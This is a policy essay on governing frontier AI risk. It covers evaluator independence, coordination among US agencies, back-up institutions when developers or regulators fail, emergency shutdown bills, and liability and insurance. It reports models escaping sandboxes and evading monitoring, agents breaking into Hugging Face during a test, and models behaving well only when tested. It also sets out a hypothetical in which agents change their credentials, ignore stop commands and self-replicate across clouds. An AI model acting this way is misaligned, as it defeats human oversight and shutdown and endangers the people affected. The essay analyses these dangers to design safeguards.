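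METR takes no money from AI companies, and Transluce is accepting only computing costs, equipment and workspace for its pilot. Neither policy removes the worry about future access. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, but Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

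Evaluators can also fail in the same way because they use the same methods. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR's team on the Hugging Face incident had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often lacked key details or was wrong. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) If several evaluators used the same model to read transcripts, they could all miss the same thing. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead every evaluator that uses that kind of test.

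In September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed a partial remedy. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to invite several organisations and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. Differences between their findings can also help to estimate how much they have all missed. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 flaws in a system and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second evaluator found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That implies a total of roughly 30, of which the two evaluators together found 25 and missed about five. This estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of flaws.

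Adding an evaluator whose access doesn't depend on the developer would help more than inviting another on the same terms. Three invited evaluators with the shared weakness described earlier miss 5.1% of dangers, and inviting a fourth would lower that only to 5.0%. If the fourth instead lacked that weakness and missed 10% of dangers on its own, the share missed by all four would fall to about 0.5%. Even if it missed half of all dangers, the share would fall to 2.5%.

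Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that audits must be mandatory because voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. That seems right, because a legal right of access is the most direct way to end evaluators' dependence on companies' consent.

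### Coordination among US agencies

Government agencies also have failures and gaps in common. On October 13, 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the senators said that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. They asked for a coordinated national response, with testing by CAISI, the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, other suitable federal facilities, and qualified outsiders.

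The letter shows that senior members of both parties thought coordination was inadequate four months after Trump's June order divided the work among agencies. It doesn't identify a test that two agencies duplicated or that all of them neglected, so it is weak evidence about how the agencies perform. The blocking of Anthropic's models in June is better evidence. CAISI reportedly thought the safeguards were strong while the NSA wanted emergency controls, and nobody seems to have been responsible for reconciling their views before the Commerce Department acted.

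Using several agencies makes sense partly because they have different expertise. At a Senate hearing in July, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told Senator Cantwell that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts who could help test models (EIN Presswire, in *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). But if a nuclear laboratory and a cybersecurity agency each test only for dangers in their own field, the cybersecurity agency is unlikely to find a nuclear risk that the laboratory overlooks.

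Specialists also need someone to put their findings together. In early 2000, the CIA learned that one member of al-Qaeda had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001, and the next month they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission compared the intelligence agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

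As head of the White House task force, Clayton could fill the physician's role for frontier AI. He would need every agency's results, including conflicting ones, and a duty to decide what follows from them. Ideally, each agency would record its conclusion before seeing the others', because otherwise the smaller agencies may defer to the NSA.

### When to share a task and when to name one holder

Overlapping duties are most useful for finding dangers, because one warning can be enough to start an investigation. Evaluators with overlapping duties should use different methods and get their access to models from different sources, and each should be accountable for the dangers it misses. A second evaluator with a legal right of access is probably worth the expense for any model that could contribute to a catastrophe.

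Giving a duty to a single holder is better when people have to act on a shared system, such as when containing an AI agent or searching for escaped ones, or when each additional person involved creates a new risk. For that second reason, as few people as the work allows should have access to the weights of a dangerous model.

Many people should be able to stop a training run, just as any worker can press the emergency button on a factory line. But only one person should be able to restart it, and only after reading every warning and recording why it is safe to continue. If several people could restart the run, whoever was in the greatest hurry would in effect decide.

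Someone must also look for tasks that no institution is responsible for. In later work, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for the design of an organisation, and the same idea can apply to a group of institutions. A regulator could keep a public list of prevention tasks, name who is responsible for each, and update it whenever a company hires a new testing partner or an agency loses its funding. For OpenAI, such a list would have shown that nobody was responsible for checking whether the company kept its own safety commitments.

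## Back-up responsibility: who takes over and how

A public list of the institutions responsible for each prevention task is little help when one of them fails, unless it also names a replacement. Back-up responsibility is a duty, assigned in advance, to take over when the institution with primary responsibility fails. Goodin recommended such duties so that onlookers wouldn't stand by while a lifeguard botched a rescue. A back-up prepares but doesn't act until the first institution has failed, whereas a second evaluator tests a model in parallel with the first. A back-up also differs from an overseer, who may order a developer to stop a system without having a duty to stop it herself.

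On a ferry, the first mate takes command if the captain can't. When a captain collapses, everyone on the bridge can see it. But if he is drunk and insists that he is fine, somebody must have the authority to declare him unfit, and the mate may be a poor choice if she has always wanted his job. She will also need the keys, a chart and a crew that obeys her, and everyone should know whether he gets the ship back once he is sober. A back-up scheme therefore has to settle five things in advance:

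1. What triggers the takeover.
2. Who finds that the first institution has failed.
3. Who succeeds it.
4. What powers and means the successor has.
5. When the task goes back.

### Existing schemes for air pollution and banks

The US Clean Air Act leaves each state to plan how it will meet national air quality standards, and makes the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the back-up. A state has up to three years after a new standard to submit a plan. Failure is usually easy to see, because it means that the state submitted nothing, submitted an incomplete plan, or submitted one that EPA disapproved. EPA makes this finding, and section 110(c) then requires it to issue a federal plan within two years, unless it first approves the state's correction. The federal plan binds power stations and factories directly, so it doesn't depend on the state's cooperation. The state resumes responsibility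 when EPA approves a state plan to replace the federal one.

EPA has used this power often, but slowly. In January 2009 it found that 37 states had not submitted complete plans for reducing haze in national parks. It then missed its own two-year deadline for many of them, and environmental groups sued. EPA set a new ozone standard in October 2015 but did not finish its federal plan for smog that drifts across state lines until March 2023. The plan covered 23 states, and the Supreme Court suspended it in June 2024.

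A takeover in Texas ended better. In December 2010, EPA took over greenhouse gas permits for large new plants there because the state refused to issue them. Companies complained that the federal permits were slow, Texas legislators changed their minds in 2013, and EPA gave the job back in 2014.

The second scheme concerns banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at American banks, but other federal agencies supervise many of them. If a supervisor is too lenient and a bank fails, the FDIC's insurance fund may have to pay. Section 8(t) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act therefore lets the FDIC recommend in writing that the supervisor take a particular enforcement action, such as ordering the bank to end a risky practice. The supervisor has 60 days to take the action or offer a plan that the FDIC accepts.

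If the supervisor does neither, the FDIC's board can vote to take the action itself if it finds, for example, that the bank is in an unsafe condition or puts the fund at risk. The FDIC then has the same powers over the bank as the supervisor. It can also act before the 60 days are up in "exigent circumstances", which the agencies are supposed to define by agreement. No authority has to be returned to the supervisor afterwards, because the FDIC takes over only a single action, not supervision of the bank.

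The FDIC seems to have used this power very rarely. It did not use it on Washington Mutual, which had about $307 billion in assets and in September 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. Two government inspectors general reported in 2010 that the bank's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had resisted the FDIC's requests to examine the bank more closely, and that the FDIC had relied on persuasion instead of its back-up power. It can't have helped that the director of the Office of Thrift Supervision was one of the FDIC's five board members and would have had a vote on whether his own agency had failed.

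In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller ones, with the ECB as their back-up. Under Article 6(5)(b) of the 2013 regulation that created this system, the ECB may take over supervision of any smaller bank "at any time" if necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. The ECB makes this decision itself, at the national authority's request or after consulting it. A later regulation lists factors the ECB must consider, including whether the national authority has ignored its instructions. Once the ECB takes over, it has its full supervisory powers, national staff must assist it, and fees from the banks cover its costs. It must return supervision to the national authority when direct supervision is no longer necessary.

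The ECB has seldom needed to step in for a national regulator. In spring 2019 it took over supervision of PNB Banka, a Latvian bank, at the Latvian regulator's request. By August 15 it had concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail, so it never handed a healthy bank back to the Latvian regulator.

EPA and the ECB both belong to a higher level of government than the bodies they replace. The FDIC has to overrule an agency at its own level, which may be why it prefers persuasion. An AI scheme would need to be much faster than EPA's. The FDIC's exception for exigent circumstances is probably the most useful model for its timing.

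### The five steps applied to AI

A developer or its regulator may fail, so each needs a back-up. The triggers for a takeover should be facts that outsiders can check, because people would argue over a general test such as "gross incompetence" while the danger grows. For a developer, the trigger could be its own report that it can't stop a system, or a system that is still running 15 minutes after a stop command. For a regulator, it could be a missed deadline, staffing below a set level, or an emergency line that goes unanswered for an hour. Some of these triggers would apply before any incident, which is desirable because an agency without engineers has, in a sense, already failed.

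Deciding who should determine that an institution has failed is harder, because a developer may hide its failure and a successor may exaggerate it. It seems best to let any of several bodies start a takeover lasting a day or two, and to require a finding from somebody independent of both institutions for a longer one. An institution's own admission should always be enough to start a takeover. The law should also treat early admissions leniently, since a developer that expects a large fine for admitting failure will delay.

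The successor depends on the task, as do the means it must have ready.

| Task | First holder | Possible back-up | What the back-up needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a system | Developer | Cloud providers, under orders from CISA | A list of the machines involved and legal power to disconnect them |
| Securing a model's weights | Developer | A national laboratory | Secure storage and a way to move or delete copies |
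| Testing a model before release | CAISI | The Department of Energy | Access to the model and staff who have practised the tests |
| Acting on incident reports in California | Office of Emergency Services | CISA | A copy of every report as it arrives |

If someone has to take over from a model's developer, they can only halt the training and keep the model safe until a competent developer resumes training. They can't take over the training itself the way the ECB takes over a bank. The developer's back-up is therefore easier to staff than it first appears, because stopping a system takes less knowledge than improving one.

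CISA could take over if CAISI were short of staff. But CAISI, CISA and the NSA all answer to the president, so CISA couldn't take over if the president had told CAISI to leave a favoured company alone. That case requires a back-up the president can't instruct, such as a state attorney general with a right to ask a federal court for an order.

Legislators most easily forget to provide the means for a back-up institution to act. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework for listing obligations that depend on unstated prerequisites, including evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A back-up scheme can fail in the same way. If CISA is supposed to disconnect machines within an hour, someone must already have listed the machines and called the cloud providers at night to check that they answer.

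The conditions for returning the task should also be written down, since the successor may want to keep its new powers and the first institution may want them back too soon. A sensible condition would be that the cause of the failure has been fixed. An agency that lost the task because it had too few staff, for example, would have to hire more before taking it back.

### Emergency powers in three US bills

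Three of the bills before Congress include emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. The table compares two of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act details come from a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Step | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
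| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who must act | The company | The developer |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |
| When the order ends | No set date | After 45 days if provisional or 90 days if final, unless renewed on a fresh finding |

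Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a covered incident includes unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a system hiding its actions from a monitor. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have happened first. This is less of a flaw than it sounds, because Homeland Security could act on interference or concealment before anyone was hurt.

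After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance by inspection or similar means. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If Homeland Security doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered denied. This is a good default because it prevents a dangerous system from restarting just because an overworked department didn't respond in time.

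But the bill is designed for a company that can stop its system and refuses to. If the company tries to obey but can't, no other body has a duty to stop the system. Homeland Security can give orders only to a company that offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, so it couldn't give them to a cloud provider that only rents out machines.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would grant a broader power, since the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify before anyone has died. A private verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, which is a long time for an imminent danger, although the verifier could refer it sooner.

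The threshold for action is much higher than the threshold for reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model, require no harm. Developers would have to report these, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk was also catastrophic and imminent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the emergency power will not cover those models.

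The July version also makes this the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would protect companies from contradictory orders, but it would also prevent any other federal agency from acting as back-up if the Commerce Secretary were slow, compromised or unwilling.

Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have released an outline of the bill, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says includes a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary would get this power almost immediately. An early power to halt models is useful, but the bill's 18-month delay means the Secretary might at first have to use it without the evaluators and safety standards that the rest of the bill would supply.

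### Whether any AI law names a successor for a failed regulator

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to name a body that takes over when the regulator fails. In California, nobody has a duty to read the incident reports if the Office of Emergency Services doesn't. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, don't appear to name a back-up body either.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but the panel can't restrict the model if the Commission ignores the alert. A member state could then sue the Commission for failing to act, under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but only after calling on it to act and waiting up to two months for a response. If the member state won,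 the court could only declare that the Commission had broken the law, which would oblige the Commission to act but wouldn't let anyone else act in its place.

For now, businesses that use AI may have to be their own back-up. *United States*, Tam's legal summary from November 2026, suggests that they consider limiting what AI systems may do and set up ways to suspend autonomous functions when necessary. This is sound advice for protecting a company's own network, but it doesn't stop copies of the same system running elsewhere.

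### The coordination gap

Companies' own safety policies also cover little of what happens once prevention has failed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) argues that these policies concentrate on testing models and setting conditions for their release. They include firm commitments to halt a deployment, but each company's triggers concern its own decisions. They don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of the company and then does nothing obviously harmful. The companies, cloud providers and agencies would be discussing such a case for the first time in a crisis.

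Mengesha's explanation is partly economic. A company that pays for standby staff bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everybody, so each company does too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which people could avert a simulated climate disaster by contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

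Other fields have reduced the problem by agreeing on procedures beforehand. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to debate what counts as "serious" during one. In the United States, designated agencies convene the companies in each critical industry. These fields had decades to build trust, however, and institutions may not have that long with AI.

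Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan for each emergency, specifying what would trigger their response, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps, and drills would test the plans. Good plans could help a company win government contracts, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when a trigger in its plan occurred.

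Such a registry could expose a deadlock that people would miss if they read each institution's plan separately. Suppose a cloud provider plans to disconnect a system when the developer asks, the developer plans to ask when CAISI confirms the danger, and CAISI plans to confirm it after examining the cloud provider's records. If the provider releases those records only after disconnecting the system, all three will wait for one another.

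Mengesha thinks transparency without legal commitments may be enough to improve coordination substantially. This is plausible for institutions that want to help but don't know what the others will do, and less so for those that would rather not act. Mengesha concedes that organisations may file detailed plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. A registry also doesn't specify who would take over. It would be most useful as the first stage of a back-up scheme, because legislators could see from the filings which tasks had no back-up and then assign one.

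### Objections to back-up schemes

A back-up may make the first institution less careful, just as extra evaluators can. A state agency that expects CISA to rescue it might not hire a night shift. The risk depends on what failure costs the first institution. Suppose a night shift would cost $5 million a year. If the agency pays nothing for a takeover, it saves $5 million by going without the night shift. If it must repay the $8 million that the successor spends, it loses $3 million in any year with a takeover. The Clean Air Act penalizes some failures in a similar way. A state that leaves an inadequate plan uncorrected can lose federal highway money after 18 to 24 months.

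Losing control of a task can also be a penalty, as Texas found when its companies tired of waiting for federal permits. But an institution that doesn't want a task won't mind losing it. A weak regulator might even welcome a takeover, because someone else would then get the blame. So the law should also require the first institution to explain its failure publicly, and the legislature should decide whether to fund that institution properly or give the task permanently to its successor.

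Early intervention may also interrupt people who know what they are doing. A developer's engineers might be minutes from containing an agent when officials arrive and demand a briefing. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and leaving ordinary assessments to specialists. The risk of disruption is a good reason not to replace specialists lightly, but it doesn't mean every kind of intervention needs such a high threshold.

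Suppose pausing a system costs $50 million a day and would prevent a $10 billion loss if the danger is real. A one-day pause is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 0.5%, but a 90-day pause costs $4.5 billion and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 45%. A scheme should therefore allow short interventions on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for long ones. The successor can also start by joining the developer's calls and copying its records, which barely disturbs the engineers and lets it take over quickly if they fail.

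Emergency powers are also open to abuse. A president could use them to punish a company that had criticised him or to help its rival. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the Brennan Center noted that officials had acted before the testing process in Trump's executive order could have started. The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards against abuse than the AI Kill Switch Act. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. A developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, and Congress receives a copy of every order. The AI Kill Switch Act allows appeals to a court and requires a report to Congress, but an order under it could last indefinitely.

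These safeguards protect companies from an official who acts too readily. The public also needs protection from an official who refuses to act because he is friends with a company's leaders or receives its donations. The FRONTIER Act could address both risks by keeping its time limits and hearings but naming a second decision-maker. For instance, if the Commerce Secretary had not decided within 24 hours of a verifier's referral, the verifier could take the evidence to a federal judge.

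A government that takes custody of a powerful hacking model may be tempted to use it. The scheme should therefore allow any successor that receives a model's weights to stop, secure and examine the model, but not to run it for any other purpose.

### When neither the developer nor the lead agency can stop a system

Suppose Congress has enacted a scheme of this kind. CAISI is the lead agency when an AI system escapes its developer's control, CISA is the named back-up, and both can give orders to cloud providers. The developer sells agents that maintain software for other businesses.

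At 1:00 a.m. on Sunday, the developer's duty engineer reports to CAISI that a group of agents has changed its own access credentials and no longer responds to stop commands. The agents are copying themselves onto machines at two cloud providers. Because the developer has reported its own failure, CAISI doesn't need to investigate whether one occurred.

At 1:30 a.m., CAISI's duty officer works out that tracing the copies will take eight engineers, but she can reach only three. The law gives her until 2:00 to confirm that CAISI can respond or to pass the task to CISA. If she does neither, it passes automatically. She passes it on at 1:40. Although she isn't to blame for the shortage, she would have been at fault for waiting in the hope that more colleagues would answer their phones.

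**2:00 a.m.** CISA's officer is in charge and tells everyone so. He orders both cloud providers to cut the listed machines off from the internet without wiping their records. The first provider finishes in 20 minutes.

**3:00 a.m.** The second provider finds that some of its machines also run the system a hospital group's nurses use to see which drugs to give. Cutting those machines off at once might kill someone. CISA lets them communicate only with the hospitals until the hospitals can switch to an older system, which takes two hours.

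**6:00 a.m.** The records show copies in a Dutch data centre, where CISA can't give orders. If it has an agreement with its Dutch counterpart, the machines may be offline within the hour. Otherwise it can only ask for help, and what the Dutch authorities must then do depends on what institutions owe when no scheme has named them as responsible.

**10:00 a.m.** Five more CAISI engineers arrive and join the search under CISA's command. CAISI does not take back the lead, because changing command now could cause the teams to search some machines twice and miss others.

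**1:00 a.m., Monday.** Nobody has found a new copy for ten hours. CISA publishes a short account of what happened and which services are still offline.

CISA's emergency powers expire after 72 hours unless it makes a written finding that the danger continues. By 1:00 a.m. on Wednesday, it has found no active copy for two days and CAISI now has eight engineers available, so CISA returns the task to CAISI. CAISI must still decide whether the developer may restart its other agents, and the developer has to show why that would be safe.

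Under the law as of December 2026, the response that night would depend mostly on voluntary cooperation. California law would give the developer up to 24 hours to report an imminent danger to life. Neither CAISI nor CISA could use an AI statute to order the cloud providers to disconnect anything, though the providers would probably do so if asked. Government lawyers would be searching for an older emergency power while the incident was under way. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed as written, Homeland Security could order the developer to shut the agents down, but the developer had already been trying to do that before it called.

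## Liability and insurance when the developer cannot pay

Once the escaped agents in that emergency are offline, the hospitals and cloud providers will want compensation, and the developer is the obvious party to pay. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, assigns prevention indirectly, because a developer that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the escape. Suppose a coding agent has a 10% chance of destroying $20 million worth of other companies' data, and a test costing $500,000 would halve that chance. The test saves a liable developer $1 million in expected damages, so the developer will run it even if regulators don't know about the test.

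### When to rely on liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the dangers of their work better than officials do, because they can choose precautions that officials wouldn't have thought of. It can also cost less to administer, since courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to visit every factory. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims might never sue.

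By these standards, liability works well in the case of the coding agent. Its developer can afford $20 million and knows the agent best, and the companies that lost their data will probably find out why.

In a catastrophe, the developer still knows the most about its model, but it may be unable to pay, and the victims may not know whom to sue. A pathogen carries no record of the model that helped design it. Even Hugging Face had to wait for OpenAI to come forward in July. Administrative costs also matter less because there are so few frontier labs to inspect. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment, and frontier AI seems to be one of them.

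Regulators make mistakes, so liability remains useful alongside regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. For example, a regulator could require all developers to use a secure sandbox, and the threat of a lawsuit would give them a reason to fix weaknesses the regulator didn't know about.

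### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since that person can lose only $30,000, he'll be no more careful than if the harm were $30,000.

Suppose a frontier developer has $50 billion in assets and a model with a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Safety work costing $1 billion would reduce the chance to 1%. The work would save society $5 billion in expectation but the developer only $0.5 billion, because the developer can't lose more than its assets. A developer that cares only about money therefore wouldn't do it.

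The developer may also build a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. Suppose the model's only benefit is $3 billion of profit for the developer, and the safety work is free but leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, which amounts to $5 billion in expected harm. Society would be better off without the model. But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to lose only $0.5 billion and goes ahead. Shavell makes the same point about an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

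The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. If the law requires the $1 billion of safety work, a developer that skips the work has a 2% chance of losing $50 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer that does the work owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so the two choices cost the same. A developer with slightly more than $50 billion in assets would therefore do the work, whereas under strict liability it would need more than $100 billion. But under negligence, a careful developer's victims get nothing. Courts must also decide what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when the technology is a few months old.

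Victims might not be able to collect even $50 billion. Much of an AI company's value comes from the profits that investors expect it to make, and they might no longer expect those profits after a catastrophe.

Insurance could put more money at stake, but a developer has little reason to buy it because most of the premium would protect other people. At a 2% risk, a fair premium for $500 billion of cover would be $10 billion, of which $9 billion would pay for losses above the developer's own assets. Shavell (2005) examines two legal remedies, a minimum level of assets and compulsory insurance. In the example, requiring assets of just over $100 billion would make the safety work worthwhile, but it would also shut out smaller companies that might be more careful.

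Compulsory insurance can strengthen a developer's incentive to invest in safety even if it doesn't cover the whole loss. If the developer had to buy $100 billion of cover in addition to its own $50 billion, the safety work would cut its fair premium by $1 billion and its own expected loss by $0.5 billion, for a total saving of $1.5 billion. But if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has done the work, the premium stays the same and the developer saves only $0.5 billion.

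Some evidence suggests that such requirements work in practice. Judson Boomhower, an economist, studied an insurance requirement that made it harder for Texas oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. However, a leaking well is a much more familiar risk than an escaped agent and much cheaper to clean up.

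### Making other developers cover the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. The proposal follows the model of US state guaranty associations, which cover a failed insurer's unpaid claims by charging the surviving insurers.

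In the example, the other developers would owe the remaining $450 billion. The developer's $1 billion of safety work would therefore save them $4.5 billion in expectation. They could share the cost of the work, refuse to do business with the developer until it did the work, or give it safety tools they had built for themselves. Friedman thinks they would also have reason to agree on common safety practices and outside audits.

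The $4.5 billion figure is realistic only if the other developers have $450 billion to lose. The table also shows what happens if there are four other developers with $50 billion each, or if the law caps each one's contribution at $20 billion.

| Who would pay | Most they could lose | Expected saving from the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible developer | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Other developers able to cover all the rest | $450 billion | $4.5 billion |
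| Four others with $50 billion each | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Four others, each liable for up to $20 billion | $80 billion | $0.8 billion |

Even with the $20 billion limit, the safety work would save the five companies a total of $1.3 billion, so it would be worth paying for jointly. But no company would pay for it alone, so they would have to agree on how to share the cost.

Friedman would divide the cost among companies according to how risky each one is, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue. The developer responsible for the harm would normally have to spend all its own money first, so that it couldn't take risks at its rivals' expense. Friedman suggests possible exceptions, such as for a developer that is close to a major safety breakthrough and would do more good if it survived. This exception seems unwise, because every developer in trouble would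 claim to be close to a breakthrough.

### The nuclear industry's pool

American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement for half a century. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the operator of a large reactor to carry $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its large reactors, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. That total also caps the industry's liability, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

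No accident has yet drawn on the pooled layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A disaster like the one at Fukushima in 2011 would cost many times more than the pool could pay. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and decommissioning there would cost ¥21.5 trillion (nearly $190 billion at the time).

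Nuclear operators do inspect one another, as Friedman hopes AI developers would. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant. But Congress had created the pool four years earlier, and operators acted only after the Three Mile Island accident. Each reactor's share of the pool was then only $5 million, so operators were probably motivated more by fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant. The nuclear case is therefore weak evidence that shared liability would lead competitors to start inspecting one another.

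### Objections to shared liability

Developers that meet to discuss safety could also collude to fix prices or write standards that keep new companies out. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law for safety agreements. A legislature could limit the exemption by requiring a regulator to attend the meetings and publish the results.

The companies might also collude after an accident. Shared liability gives each of them a reason to prevent a rival's catastrophe, but also a reason to help the rival deny responsibility afterward, because none of them pays if a court finds that the rival's model wasn't the cause. The other developers would be the best-informed outside witnesses but would have a financial interest in the finding, so courts would need evidence from investigators whom no developer employs.

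The scheme also seems unfair to careful companies. Collins objected to equal shares because Dawn, who took care with the bookcase, has no reason to pay for Tim's stumble. Charging riskier companies more only partly solves this, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care, so a large, cautious developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Friedman mentions treating the other companies' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay over time. That would be fairer, but a developer that has just gone bankrupt is unlikely to repay much.

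A careful company might still owe something on other grounds, because it benefits from the industry's growth and adds to the pressure on its rivals to hurry by competing with them. These are reasons to ask it for a limited contribution, but not to make it risk everything it owns.

A single catastrophe could also bankrupt the whole industry. If four companies with $50 billion each together owed $450 billion, all four would fail, and the victims would still be $250 billion short. The bankrupt companies would then be guarding the weights of the country's most dangerous models with staff they could no longer pay. Price-Anderson avoids this problem by capping each reactor's contribution and collecting it in annual instalments. A similar cap for AI seems necessary, even though it would leave more of the harm uncompensated.

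### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. But insurance also makes the insured company less worried about accidents, a problem known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's incentive to prevent accidents outweighs moral hazard.

Trout argues that insurance can make companies more careful if two conditions hold. First, something must already be making them less careful than they should be. Trout finds several such causes in frontier AI, including limited assets, a race for customers and overconfident founders. Second, the insurer must be able to overcome the moral hazard that insurance creates. It can inspect the company, charge more for risky conduct, leave part of every loss with the company, or refuse to insure it.

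According to Trout, insurers can help most with rare, large accidents that hurt people other than customers. Customers can stop buying a product that harms them, but a hospital harmed by an AI agent it never bought can't put that pressure on the agent's developer. One example Trout gave in December 2025 was a model that copies itself out of a test and commits several major cybercrimes, and seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

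Insurers' record as regulators is mixed. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Elsewhere, insurers have charged too little to win business, or have encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

Trout proposes a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to buy cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The law would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. This insurer would have no competitor to undercut, and its inspectors could compare several developers' precautions without revealing any developer's secrets to its rivals. The law would forbid pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

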